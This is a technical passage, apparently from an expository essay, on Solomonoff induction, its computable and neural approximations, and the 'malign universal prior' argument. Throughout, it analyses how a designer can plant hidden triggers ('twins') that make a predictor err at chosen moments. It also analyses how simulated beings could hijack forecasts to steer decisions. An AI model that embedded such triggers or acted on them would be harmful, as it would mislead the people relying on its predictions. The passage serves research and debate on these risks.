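Giving the predictor more data is an alternative to looking for a better machine. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that Solomonoff induction doesn't explicitly account for background knowledge, and they offer two ways to add it. The first gives the background text to every program as an extra input, so that a hypothesis counts as simple if it is easy to describe with the help of the text. The second puts the text in front of the sequence, so that the predictor has learned from it before anyone uses its forecasts.

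When the text is given as an extra input, it doesn't rule out any hypothesis, because no program has to predict it. It can only make descriptions shorter. Suppose the honest rule takes 200 bits to describe and the text contains it in full. A program can then point to the right passage, which might take 20 bits. The 180 bits saved more than offset a 50-bit advantage that an unlucky choice of machine gives to some unrelated hypothesis. But a twin can point to the same passage, so it also saves 180 bits and keeps its lead.

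Text that comes first in the sequence also tests hypotheses. The following example compares an unlucky machine with a malicious one, using only the formulas for updating weights. The background text is 1,000 bits long, and an honest rule predicts every bit with certainty. On the unlucky machine, the hypothesis that the data are coin flips starts with $2^{50}$ times the weight of the honest rule, a 50-bit advantage. On the malicious machine, a twin of the honest rule with its trigger at bit 1,001 has the same advantage.

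| Bits observed | Lead of the coin-flip hypothesis, in bits | Lead of the twin, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1,000 | −950 | 50 |
| 1,001 | −951 | refuted |

The coin-flip hypothesis gives each observed bit a probability of one half, so it loses one bit of its lead each time. After the background text, the odds are $2^{950}$ to 1 in favour of the honest rule. On the unlucky machine, the predictor makes about fifty poor forecasts, but all of them concern the background text, where nobody relies on them. On the malicious machine, it predicts the same text almost without error, but at bit 1,001, the first bit that matters, it gives the true bit a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$.

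A single observation at the trigger would have helped more than the whole text. People who compile background data should therefore aim for variety, but even broad coverage can leave most of the danger in place. Suppose the designer divides the weight equally among fifty twins, each with a different trigger word, and the honest rule again has a weight of $2^{-50}$. The background text contains 49 of the trigger words and so refutes 49 twins. The last twin started with a fiftieth of the total weight, so it still leads the honest rule by 44 bits. The predictor lost only 5.6 bits while reading the text, and its remaining error budget shrank by the same amount.

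A designer who knows the background text can easily choose a trigger that doesn't occur in it. If others compile the text after the designer has committed to a machine, the designer has to guess what won't be in the text.

### Learning from separate documents

Putting a collection of documents in front of the sequence also has drawbacks. Young points out that the order of the documents may carry information that isn't in any of them, for example if someone has sorted them. The predictor may then settle on a more complicated program than the one that generated the documents.

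Hierarchical induction can instead treat the collection $X$ as a set. Each machine assigns a probability to each document separately, and the hyperprior is updated by multiplication:

$$\mathcal H(U_i\mid X)=\mathcal H(U_i)\prod_{x\in X}M_{U_i}(x).$$

The order of the factors makes no difference. The new weights add up to less than one, but their ratios are correct. If a machine $U_\mu$ on the list generated the documents, the total log loss on the whole collection exceeds that of $U_\mu$ by less than

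$$-\log_2\mathcal H(U_\mu)$$

bits, however many documents there are. With a weight of $2^{-50}$ and 1,000 documents, the average excess is below 0.05 bits per document.

Most sources of real documents are not universal machines. If one describes such a source by a program on some universal machine, one would have to add the program's length to the bound once per document, because every machine starts afresh with each document. Young suggests that adding it once is enough, but for a 100-bit program and 1,000 documents, the guarantee would weaken from about 100 bits to about 100,000. One can restore the original bound by including non-universal machines in the list, which the equivalence theorem permits.

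The fresh start also prevents a twin from waiting for the 10,001st document. This follows from the formula, because no machine on the list can count documents. A trigger has to be something within a document, such as a particular phrase or a length that no earlier document has reached.

Suppose a hostile machine has a detour of 20 bits and a twin that errs after a certain phrase. If a predictor uses this machine alone and restarts it for each document, it loses 20 bits every time the phrase occurs, or 2,000 bits over 100 such documents. Suppose instead that a hyperprior gives this machine almost all the weight and an honest machine $2^{-40}$. The predictor then loses 20 bits on the first document with the phrase, 19 on the second and 1 on the third, after which the honest machine dominates. The total is 40 bits, as the bound requires. But if the phrase doesn't occur in any training document,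 the two machines assign the training data the same probability, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. When a user's document first contains the phrase, the predictor gives the true continuation a probability of about one in a million.

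## Computable and learned approximations

No program can exactly compute any of the predictors described so far. To get forecasts, people have to use a computable approximation, such as a search through short, fast programs or a trained neural network. Approximation weakens both of the usual arguments for tolerating a badly chosen machine, namely that predictors on different machines converge and that their total error is bounded.

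### The price of computability

Critics object that Solomonoff forecasts depend on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute them. Defenders tend to answer the first objection by saying that any two universal priors converge, and the second by saying that programs can approximate the forecasts. Neth argues that the two replies don't work together, because computable approximations need not converge.

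The argument rests on a construction Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor $p$ whose probabilities add up to one, the construction starts a sequence with 0 and then makes each further bit the one to which $p$ assigns the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running $p$. But after the first bit, $p$ never gives the true bit a probability above one half. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit on every later forecast, and it gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero.

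Each computable predictor has such a blind spot, which can differ between predictors. Let $p'$ always forecast a fair coin. Its Putnam sequence consists only of 0s. Let $p$ divide its weight equally between the fair coin and the hypothesis that every bit is 0. If the data are all 0s, $p$ gives the next 0 a probability close to 1 after twenty bits, while $p'$ still gives it probability 1/2 after a trillion. The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because $p$ gives positive probability to a sequence to which $p'$ gives probability 0. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that in such cases $p$ must give positive probability to the two predictors' largest disagreement about any event approaching the maximum of 1, even though both receive the same data.

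Two approximations can disagree because they apply the same method to different machines or different methods to the same machine. So even if researchers agreed on a natural machine, they would still have to choose a method. They could admit only approximations that rule out the same events, but all of these would then rule out some computable sequence in advance, whereas Solomonoff's predictor was supposed to make no assumption beyond computability.

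Neth considers the objection that an approximation is only a tool for reporting the forecasts of an ideal prior that someone holds. He grants that this would solve the problem but doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it cannot compute.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg accepts that every computable approximation loses universal reliability, which he regards as the one distinctive virtue of ideal Solomonoff prediction. He adds that the label "approximation" means little, because any computable prediction method counts as one if the universal machine is defined to run only that method within some finite limits. A malicious designer can build such a machine by making the programs for all other methods longer than the limit on program length. Sterkenburg advises examining the assumptions of the method in use instead of appealing to the ideal.

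Neth's argument removes the guarantee of convergence but doesn't show that the approximations people use will diverge on real data. Losing the guarantee matters most when the machine is badly chosen rather than malicious. Convergence ensured that the data would eventually outweigh a machine's arbitrary biases, though it never protected against a twin before its trigger. A computable predictor is certain to overcome those biases only if its hypotheses include a good enough description of the data's source.

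### Limits on length and running time

The most direct approximation limits the programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) define a version that includes only programs of at most $L$ bits, stops each after $s$ steps and cuts off its output at $n$ symbols. Each program keeps its usual weight. For a fixed machine and fixed data, the resulting prior rises towards the universal prior as the limits grow.

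The error bound still holds for programs within the limits, so if one of them prints the data and is 300 bits long, the total log loss is at most 300 bits. Putnam's sequence doesn't contradict this, because the program that prints it can be short but has to run the entire predictor at every step. With $L=30$ and $s=1{,}000$, that could mean running two billion programs for a total of two trillion steps, far beyond the time limit.

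A calculation from these definitions shows that the limits also give a hostile designer something new to exploit. Suppose the length limit $L$ is 1,000 bits and an honest program for the ordinary machine $U$ is 990 bits long. The designer builds a machine that runs a hostile version of $U$ if the first input bit is a 1, and an unaltered $U$ only after twenty 0s. The honest program now needs 1,010 bits and is excluded, while the same program run on the hostile version needs 991 and is kept. In the unlimited predictor, the twenty extra bits would have added at most twenty bits of loss. In the limited predictor, once the trigger occurs and the hostile version's predictions fail, there may be no good program left, and the errors may continue for as long as the predictor runs.

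A designer can also exclude honest programs by making them slow. The definition of a universal machine sets no minimum speed, so the designer can insert a million idle steps before each bit that an honest program prints. This doesn't affect the ideal predictor, but under a time limit it can remove every useful honest program without lengthening any of them.

A *speed prior* lowers a program's weight gradually as its running time grows, so there is no sharp cut-off. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2002, and Filan, Leike and Hutter studied the loss bounds and computing time of such priors in 2016. In a simple version, a program of $\ell$ bits that has taken $t$ steps to print the data so far has a weight of $2^{-\ell}/t$. Keeping only this program's contribution, the total log loss is at most

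$$\ell+\log_2 t.$$

For a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, the limit keeps growing, but very slowly, from about 140 bits after a million forecasts to about 180 after a trillion.

A speed prior gives little protection against twins, because a twin runs the same program as its original and adds only a check for the trigger. If a machine needs a $k$-bit prefix and up to $f$ times as many steps to imitate another, the extra loss under this simple speed prior is at most $k+\log_2 f$ bits. Slowing honest programs by a factor of a million therefore has about the same effect as making them twenty bits longer. A designer who makes the honest programs' running time double with every output bit can halve their weight at each step indefinitely. Preventing this would require admitting only machines that imitate each other reasonably fast.

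Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* debated in 2025 whether such bounds are reassuring. One proposed a predictor that gives equal weight to all programs of a fixed length that run within a time limit. He argued that it seemed to behave sanely because the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with any efficient predictor in the pool never exceeds that predictor's complexity in bits. He also claimed that it is roughly independent of the choice of machine. This holds only if the honest programs still fit within the length and time limits after translation to another machine, as the example of the 990-bit program shows.

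Another commenter replied that a time limit would usually exclude the physics of our universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. The search would then find some efficient program that predicts well, perhaps a different induction method with its own prior. The proposer accepted this because scientists also use approximations that take less computation, and he trusted the error bound to keep such a program accurate. The critic answered that a program can predict well on average, stay far below the bound and still make false predictions at strategically chosen moments. It could also give false forecasts about actions nobody is likely to take.

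The critic is right that the bound limits only the total error, not when the errors occur, and that it doesn't cover forecasts about actions nobody takes. But the bound doesn't imply that a harmful program will have enough weight to control a forecast. That depends on how many programs of the fixed length behave like it and how many behave honestly.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

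Even a limited search through programs soon becomes too slow. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead generated random programs, ran them and trained neural networks to predict the next symbol of the output directly. A network that minimised the average log loss perfectly would give the same forecasts as a mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often the generator produces them.

Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote the programs in a small universal language with seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a loose upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, computed from shortened versions of the programs that generated the data. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, became slightly more accurate on fifteen algorithmic tasks after training only on random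 programs.

In a separate test, the networks were trained on sources for which an optimal predictor is known. The largest transformer matched that predictor on sequences of the training length, 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of network, did better. Training placed no requirement on predictions past the 256th symbol, so for a transformer the 257th can act as an unintended trigger for bad predictions.

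Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, arguing that accurate prediction is compatible with Solomonoff-like weights over programs but isn't evidence of them. A low average loss doesn't show what a network will do after a history absent from the test data.

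Li and Teng's *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that Genewein and colleagues placed the method within a broader theory of compression by pretrained networks in 2026. Genewein and colleagues also stressed that the theory did not yet cover networks with limited capacity or imperfect training, a gap that Li and Teng address.

### How a small average gap can hide a large error

Let $\xi$ be the ideal mixture and $\rho$ a trained predictor. Li and Teng measure the quality of the approximation by $\eta$, an upper limit on the expected extra log loss of $\rho$ over an entire sequence drawn from $\xi$:

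$$\mathbf{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right]\le\eta.$$

This is the natural measure because ordinary training minimises average log loss, and $\xi$ attains the minimum. An $\eta$ of 0.01 means that the network's total log loss, summed over all symbols, is on average 0.01 bits higher than that of $\xi$.

For a single source $\mu$ with weight $w_\mu$, Li and Teng prove that the total expected squared error of $\rho$ is at most about

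$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The squared errors are summed over both possible next bits, and the figures below follow this convention. The first term resembles the bound on the ideal predictor's total error. The second is the extra error from approximation. With a universal prior, $w_\mu$ is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the second term is of the order of $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$. Ten more bits of source complexity add about ten to the first term but multiply the second by about a thousand.

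The proof that the second term is unavoidable uses a prefix that is rare under the mixture but certain under one source. Suppose a deterministic source prints the sequence $z$, and the mixture gives a prefix $y$ of $z$ probability $q=2^{-20}$. The proof changes the ideal predictor only by replacing its next $N$ forecasts along $z$ after $y$ with coin flips.

A sequence drawn from the mixture reaches any given one of the changed forecasts with a probability of at most $2^{-20}$. Replacing a forecast for one bit with a coin flip costs at most one bit of expected log loss at that point. The average cost of all the changes is therefore at most $N\times 2^{-20}$ bits. With $\eta=0.01$, one can afford

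$$N=\left\lfloor 0.01\times 2^{20}\right\rfloor=10{,}485$$

spoiled forecasts. On the source that prints $z$, the predictor encounters every one of them. The true bit has a probability of 1 and receives one half, so each forecast adds $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$ to the squared error. The total is about 5,240. If nearly all of the probability of $y$ comes from this source, the ideal predictor's squared error on the whole sequence is at most about 13.9.

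The penalty grows as the prefix becomes rarer. In each row of the table, the source's weight approximately equals the prefix's probability, and $\eta$ is 0.01.

| Probability of the prefix | Spoiled forecasts | Squared error they add on this source | Limit for the ideal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 10 | 5 | 6.9 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 10,485 | 5,242 | 13.9 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 10,737,418 | 5,368,709 | 20.8 |

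For the proof to match the upper bound, the prefix must be about as rare as the source itself, which isn't guaranteed because many other programs may begin with the same bits. Li and Teng solve this with strings of $m$ ones, a zero and then $m$ further bits. At least one of these strings has a complexity of $m$ bits or more. No string in this family is a prefix of another, so a standard theorem limits each one's probability under the universal mixture to about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the string's complexity. A source that prints the complex string followed by zeros forever is hardly more complex than the string. There is one such source for every $m$, so the worst case occurs on infinitely many sources.

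Li and Teng report that AI tools helped develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked and revised. The rare-prefix construction is short enough to verify by hand. It shows that a predictor with a tiny $\eta$ *can* be this bad on some source, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce one.

The same calculation applies to a single confident error. Giving the true bit a probability of $\varepsilon$ at one point after $y$ adds at most $2^{-20}\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of loss on average. If this average must stay within $\eta=0.01$, $\varepsilon$ can be as low as $2^{-10{,}485}$. In an exact predictor, a twenty-bit detour can reduce the true bit's probability only by a factor of about a million, however rare the trigger is, whereas in an approximation a rarer trigger allows a larger error. The error also needs no twin in the prior, because it is a fault in the approximation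 and not a prediction of any hypothesis.

### Why the average looks good

The damage almost disappears when averaged over sources according to their prior weights. Li and Teng prove that the average excess squared error is at most $\eta\ln 2$, which is 0.0069 for $\eta=0.01$. The bound follows because the average error of $\rho$ exactly equals the average error of $\xi$ plus the squared distance between their forecasts on data drawn from $\xi$.

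The two results are consistent in the example because the source with an error of 5,242 has a weight of about one in a million and therefore adds only 0.005 to the average. A benchmark that samples sources in the same proportions as training would almost never include this source. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast between the average error and the error on a rare source helps explain why language models can do well on broad tests and badly on rare tasks.

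More training data helps only if it includes the rare histories. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained for 500,000 rounds on batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences if none was repeated. A prefix with a probability of $2^{-20}$ would appear in about 61 of them. One with a probability of $2^{-40}$ would have about a one in 17,000 chance of appearing at all. Li and Teng prove that the part of the average error due to finite data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the smallest probability of any possible sequence. If that probability is $2^{-20}$, the exponential decline begins only after more than 500 billion sequences. Their theorem also covers only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences, so it doesn't apply to the transformers' failure at 1,024 symbols.

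### Changing the machine after training

Suppose a network learns from the programs of one universal machine, and people then use it on sources that are typical of another. Li and Teng treat this as a change of prior. If no source's new weight is more than $C$ times its old weight, the average excess squared error under the new prior is at most

$$\ln 2\,\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2.$$

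For two machines whose complexities differ by at most $c$ bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^c$. One factor of $2^c$ comes from the difference in complexity, and the other allows for a difference between the normalizing constants of the weights.

With $c=10$, $C$ can reach $4^{10}$, or about a million. For $\eta=0.01$, the term $C\eta$ is then about 10,500, whereas an exact predictor incurs at most $\log_2 C$, or 20 bits, of extra log loss for the same change of prior. Li and Teng give an upper bound of order $c+4^c\eta$, omitting constants. With the constants from the formula above, the limit on the squared error is about 7,900. A real network may have a much lower error. If the two totals are roughly equal, $C$ is only about $2^{10}$ and $C\eta$ falls to about 10.

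Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, and at that size the guarantee is of no practical use. For $c=100$, even the smaller factor, $2^{100}$, is about $10^{30}$, so $\eta$ would have to be around $10^{-29}$ to keep $C\eta$ near 10.

### Training for the rare cases

The most direct remedy is to give important but rare sources a larger share of the training data. If a family of sources receives a share $\lambda$, Li and Teng's bound for that family depends on $\lambda$ instead of its original weight. If the designers devote 1 per cent of training to the source from the example and again achieve $\eta=0.01$ on the new mixture, the limit on the total squared error for that source falls from about 11,500 to 8.4. The same reasoning supports mixing old data into later training, so that a network can learn a new task without losing too much accuracy on earlier ones.

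This works well when people know which tasks they have neglected, but they would have to guess the right family first to defend against a trigger that someone has hidden. Li and Teng also propose sorting the sources into categories and minimising the loss on the worst category, but a trigger that is rare within its category can still go undetected.

Another proposal requires no categories. Training squares each whole sequence's log loss, or raises it to a higher power, before averaging and minimising, so that rare, very large losses count for more. With the square, the term $\eta/w_\mu$ becomes $\sqrt{\eta/w_\mu}$. For a weight of $2^{-20}$ and an $\eta$ of 0.01, this reduces the term from 10,486 to about 102, although $\eta$ now measures the gap in the new objective and may be harder to keep small. The bound also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The improvement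 applies to every source in the pool, including untested ones.

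## Hostile hypotheses under an innocent machine

So far, twins have come from a designer who built them into the machine or from an accident of program length. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that an ordinary universal prior contains hostile twins that nobody put there. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that predictors elsewhere give weight to the program that simulates them. They could then make its output match a predictor's data until an important decision depends on the forecast, and then change the output. People who accept the argument call the universal prior *malign*. No theorem supports the argument. It depends on comparing program lengths that nobody can compute, so most of the debate is about which of two rough estimates is larger.

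### Twins that nobody wrote

Christiano's argument is easiest to follow in Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). In Xu's example, a predictor forecasts what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and then read off the typing. The largest simulation may have the shortest program, because the universe could have simpler starting conditions than the Earth and the universal prior doesn't penalise running time. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and read the typing off their simulation.

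A program can be short even if it predicts typing in this roundabout way. Xu imagines a language that works like Python, except that the programmer has to type each letter or digit outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write most programs in it is to put ordinary Python in quotes and type out, with each letter repeated ten times, the command that executes quoted text. Similarly, the shortest description of some data may work by describing a simple universe whose inhabitants produce the data.

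A short program can specify a universe with fixed laws, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. To serve as a hypothesis about data, the program must also specify an *output channel*, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. Inhabitants who understand their universe's physics can guess which channels take few bits to specify, take control of them, and send a copy of the predictor's data through them. The program keeps its weight as long as the copy is accurate.

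Xu rejects the objection that a program that predicts correctly for $N$ bits and then falsely must be longer than one that stays correct. The program's text, Xu argues, contains neither the trigger nor the false forecast. Both result from the inhabitants' plans, which result from the laws and the starting conditions. A designer who flips bit $t$ has to specify $t$ in the machine, whereas the simulators find the important moment themselves.

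### The comparison in bits

As with any twin, the odds between the two hypotheses stay the same until the trigger, so they depend only on program length. Cole Wyeth's 2025 post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai that splits each program into three parts:

$$L_{\text{honest}}=K(\text{laws})+K(\text{start}\mid\text{laws})+K(\text{observer}),$$

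$$L_{\text{hostile}}=K(\text{laws}')+K(\text{start}'\mid\text{laws}')+K(\text{simulation}).$$

Primed symbols refer to the simulators' universe. The hostile program has $2^{L_{\text{honest}}-L_{\text{hostile}}}$ times the weight of the honest one. The last term of the first line is the number of bits needed to *locate the observer*, which means specifying which place and time in the universe supply the data and how to turn physical events there into 0s and 1s.

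Wei Dai assumes that both universes are deterministic and have the same laws, so their programs can differ only in the starting conditions and the pointers. The simulators' technology adds nothing to the program's length because it develops from the laws. If their civilisation runs a trillion simulations of the predictor's planet, and a pointer to each is about as long as a pointer to the real planet, the simulations together get about a trillion times the real planet's weight, an advantage of about 40 bits.

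Locating the observer could take many more than 40 bits. The following estimate is not from the literature. The observable universe contains about $10^{246}$ Planck-sized cells of space and time, so a plain address for one of them takes about 800 bits. The honest program has to include the address of a particular camera or keyboard. The simulators can choose a channel that is easy to specify, but they also have to choose which predictor to imitate. If they devote one thousandth of their effort to this predictor, by choosing at random or by using many channels, specifying its share takes ten bits.

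Apart from the address, the figures in this table are invented to show which items matter.

| Item | Honest program, in bits | Hostile program, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 400 | 400 |
| Starting conditions | 200 | 200 |
| Observer's address and how to read the data there | 850 | – |
| Simulators' output channel | – | 100 |
| This predictor's share of their effort, one in a trillion | – | 40 |
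| Total | 1,450 | 740 |

The hostile program leads by 710 bits, so at the trigger the true continuation gets a probability of about $2^{-710}$. The honest program would catch up only if the predictor's share fell to $2^{-750}$. The share could be that small because the simulators have to single out our universe among all those they consider, and then one predictor within it. The argument therefore depends on whether picking out an important predictor takes fewer bits than picking out an arbitrary sensor.

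Xu estimates that a universe with intelligent inhabitants takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. His low estimate uses 6 bytes for the Game of Life, the smallest of four program lengths he lists for it, plus 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for the channel. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody has shown that any arrangement of an 8-by-8 block of cells leads to intelligent life.

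Xu also argues that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that still fits them must be at least that long. A few hundred bytes to describe another universe would then hardly matter. However, a program can point to where the observations occur instead of containing them, and in a deterministic universe an 800-bit address would be enough. If physics involves chance, the honest program must also specify the outcomes of random events, but the simulators need the same outcomes, so the added length roughly cancels.

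In Wei Dai's version, the simulators can end each simulation after intervening and start a new one from the current state of the predictor's universe. Their weight would then never decline, and the predictor should constantly expect departures from normal physics. But this can't continue forever on data from a deterministic source. With an honest program of 1,450 bits, Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on the probabilities given to wrong bits allows only about a thousand near-certain false alarms. Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by noting that moments with short descriptions become rare over time. He adds that this happens slowly, so the threat of intervention could affect forecasts for many years.

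### Guessing which machine the predictor uses

The simulators can't observe the predictor's machine, so they have to estimate which machines other civilisations use. Xu recommends that they concentrate on predictors whose machine gives their own universe a short program. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine, and that about one decision in a thousand is important. If the simulators ignore all other predictors and decisions, each remaining one gets a share between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$ times as large. Supporters call this increase the *anthropic update*, and it amounts to 30 to 40 bits.

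The formulas above imply how a peculiar machine affects this attack, though the literature doesn't state it explicitly. If the machine has the simulators' physics among its basic operations, their program gets shorter and the attack becomes stronger. A plain detour of $k$ zeros lengthens the honest program and the simulators' program equally, so it doesn't change the odds between them. A machine with our physical laws and the camera's address built in would weaken the attack. If building these in shortened the honest program in the table to 50 bits, it would lead the hostile one by 690 bits.

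Xu also considers choosing the machine at random, or making it depend on precise historical details that take a lot of computation to simulate. The simulators then couldn't predict which machine the predictor will use, and would lose the part of the anthropic update that comes from knowing it. He sees this as vulnerable because some universes may be able to simulate history with little computation, and simulators in different universes may coordinate so that each benefits in turn. Even if random choice works perfectly, it removes only the 20 to 30 bits that the simulators gained by knowing the machine. In the table's example, they would still lead by about 680 bits.

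### Can the simulators control the output?

The simplest output channels may start at the beginning of time, long before anyone evolves to control them. Christiano replies, according to Xu, that the honest program has the same problem, because a camera starts recording billions of years after its universe begins. A program can specify a very late starting time in few bits if the number has a short description. The simulators also only need a channel that is easier to specify than the camera.

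In an exchange with Christiano, one critic objected that the simulators can't see the program's output. Nothing inside a simulated universe shows which events the program prints, or whether a given event counts as a 0 or a 1, and for every program that prints a 1 there is an equally long one that prints a 0. However intelligent the simulators are, they have no evidence to reason from. Christiano answered that this uncertainty halves the weight of the honest program too. He added that the simulators can encode their message in several ways at once, such as in huge structures or unusually energetic particles. Most of these attempts may fail, but together they only need to outweigh the programs that happen to read one particular camera.

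The critic then proposed a rival to both programs. If simulators gain by concentrating on important data, a short program could do the same without them. It would run the universal prior but keep only data on which important decisions depend, and it would contain no one with a motive to deceive. The critic guessed that this program would take about 30 bits, compared with about 96 for the simulators' route: 18 for intelligent life, 18 for a channel that hasn't started printing, 40 for guessing the channel, 15 for the decision to imitate important data and 5 for the decision to mislead. Christiano thought it would be easier to specify some striking feature that an advanced civilisation could produce on purpose than to specify what makes a prediction important. Neither side has written its program, so the estimated 66-bit difference is weak evidence that the critic's is shorter.

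### Would they bother?

Even if simulators could control a channel, they might have better uses for their resources. They would have to search many universes for predictors and simulate their histories, and would gain only some influence over distant decisions. Xu replies that the search takes a roughly fixed amount of resources and could give them influence in many universes. Christiano conceded in an earlier exchange that exact historical simulations might take enough resources to make the true prior harmless on real data. He also argued that small gains can't make the prior safe, because each simulator gains little only if many are already competing. If few are trying, each gains a lot of influence, which attracts more.

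Competing simulators that push in different directions might also cancel each other out. Xu answers that weights fall exponentially with program length, so a single simple universe may dominate. If a hundred universes instead have equal weight, each could intervene with a probability of 1 per cent, control about a hundredth of the decisions, and lose less than seven bits of weight.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises a more basic difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior, so nobody in a computable universe can use it exactly, and simulators can only simulate people who use an approximation. But a practical approximation favours programs that run fast, and a program that simulates billions of years of cosmic history is extremely slow. The simulators may therefore be able to influence the exact prior but not the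 approximations people use.

The simulators also face a problem of self-reference, because to learn which forecasts they can influence, they would have to simulate a predictor that runs their own universe. Such a simulation always lags behind the universe that contains it, so when it reaches the moment the predictor reads their output, that moment is already in their past. nostalgebraist accepts that they might guess the future instead, but they would need to forecast the predictor's world over an enormous span of time.

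A commenter on nostalgebraist's post thought that guessing would be enough, since an expert who competes with nine others to advise a government can work out how to gain its trust without simulating the government or the other nine. Nostalgebraist replied that an approximation inside an approximation may behave quite differently from the ideal, as a thin layer of air around a wing changes the forces on the whole wing. The commenter doubted that this happens here, and added that the argument also works for a prior over a finite set of programs that always finish, because those programs could still include universes with clever inhabitants. The expert example shows that someone can influence a process without fully simulating it, but not that anyone could do so across universes with the precision the argument needs.

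Wyeth used to reject the malign-prior argument for another reason. He thought that if the universal prior assigns a high probability to a simulation, we should too, so the forecasts are not mistaken. He changed his mind because we know that whatever makes predictions about our universe is a physical part of it, but the universal prior gives no extra weight to hypotheses in which a computer inside the world makes the forecasts. A pointer to the inside of a star or a cloud of dust gets the same weight as an equally long pointer to a laboratory. Simulators who care only about decision-makers never imitate the view from inside a star, so their hypotheses need fewer bits to locate the observer.

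Even so, Wyeth thinks the prior is probably not malign in practice because the argument depends on so many conditions. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants must care strongly about influencing other computable universes, have vast computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. The predictor's universe must be computable and preferably simple, and the predictor must be able to reason about the simulators, who are hard to model. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but several of these conditions could fail independently.

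### A simpler argument about simulations

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the argument for malignity doesn't need most of the machinery of Solomonoff induction. In his example, a civilisation must either go to war with its neighbours or accept their demands. It asks an honest, superintelligent oracle how likely its president is to approve of each choice ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But the oracle concludes that simulations of such pivotal moments vastly outnumber real ones, so it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that most simulators share the neighbours' values and would show it an approving president after a surrender. It therefore predicts approval for surrender, and the civilisation gives in.

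Matolcsi gives two reasons for the failure. First, simulating only the oracle and its observations takes little compute, so the oracle has much more reason than an ordinary citizen to believe that it is in a simulation. Second, the civilisation asked for a probability when it needed an answer weighted by importance. If simulations outnumber reality by a million to one, but the real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one, the importance-weighted answer favours reality by a thousand to one.

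In Matolcsi's version, the simulators gain influence by running many simulations, while in Christiano's a single simulation can be enough if it has a short description. Matolcsi sees little other difference, although he accepts that description length may be the more correct measure in an infinite universe, where counting simulations makes no sense. Matolcsi's version doesn't depend on program length, so choosing a better universal machine would not help, but it requires an oracle that reasons about simulations. Under the universal prior, the predictor only adds up the weights of programs, and all the reasoning about who is simulating whom takes place inside some of those programs.

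Vanessa Kosoy also thinks the problem goes beyond the universal prior. In a review posted under Xu's article, she argues that any sufficiently powerful system is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses directly describe its own observations and actions (she calls such systems *cartesian*), and it can estimate which civilisations exist and what they would simulate. To explain a camera's data, an ordinary physical theory needs a rule linking its events to the camera's readings, which adds bits to the hypothesis. Simulators can make their version of the rule short. Xu had suggested that the problem may not matter in practice because the universal prior is hard to compute, but Kosoy disagrees and thinks speed priors and neural networks could also be affected.

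A commenter replied to Kosoy that he could not imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any such cosmic argument, and suggested that an AI system could stop and ask for help when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that a system that stops at every small conflict would always be stopping. She added that if it tolerates some conflict, the hostile hypotheses will win, because they explain so many bits that the honest one does not. She assumes that the hostile hypotheses explain far more bits, which is the disputed part of Christiano's argument.

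### Changing the programs or the penalty

Letting programs output probabilities instead of bits doesn't help against hostile hypotheses. Wood and colleagues' equivalence theorem shows that both kinds of program produce the same class of priors. Simulators who can send bits through a channel can also send probabilities. The rest of this comparison between remedies and the malign-prior argument is mostly inferred from the definitions.

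Reading inputs can greatly reduce the number of bits a program needs to locate the observer. If a program receives a detailed record of the observer's situation, it can simulate the universe, search for the place where the record occurs and read what comes next. A short search routine then replaces the 850 bits for the camera in the table. The hostile program gets the same record, though, and can pass it to the simulators through a channel that they watch, so they no longer have to guess which predictor to imitate. This saves the 40 bits for the predictor's share but requires a second channel to receive the input. If that channel also takes 100 bits and the search routine takes 200, both programs need 800 bits, and the hostile program loses its 710-bit lead.

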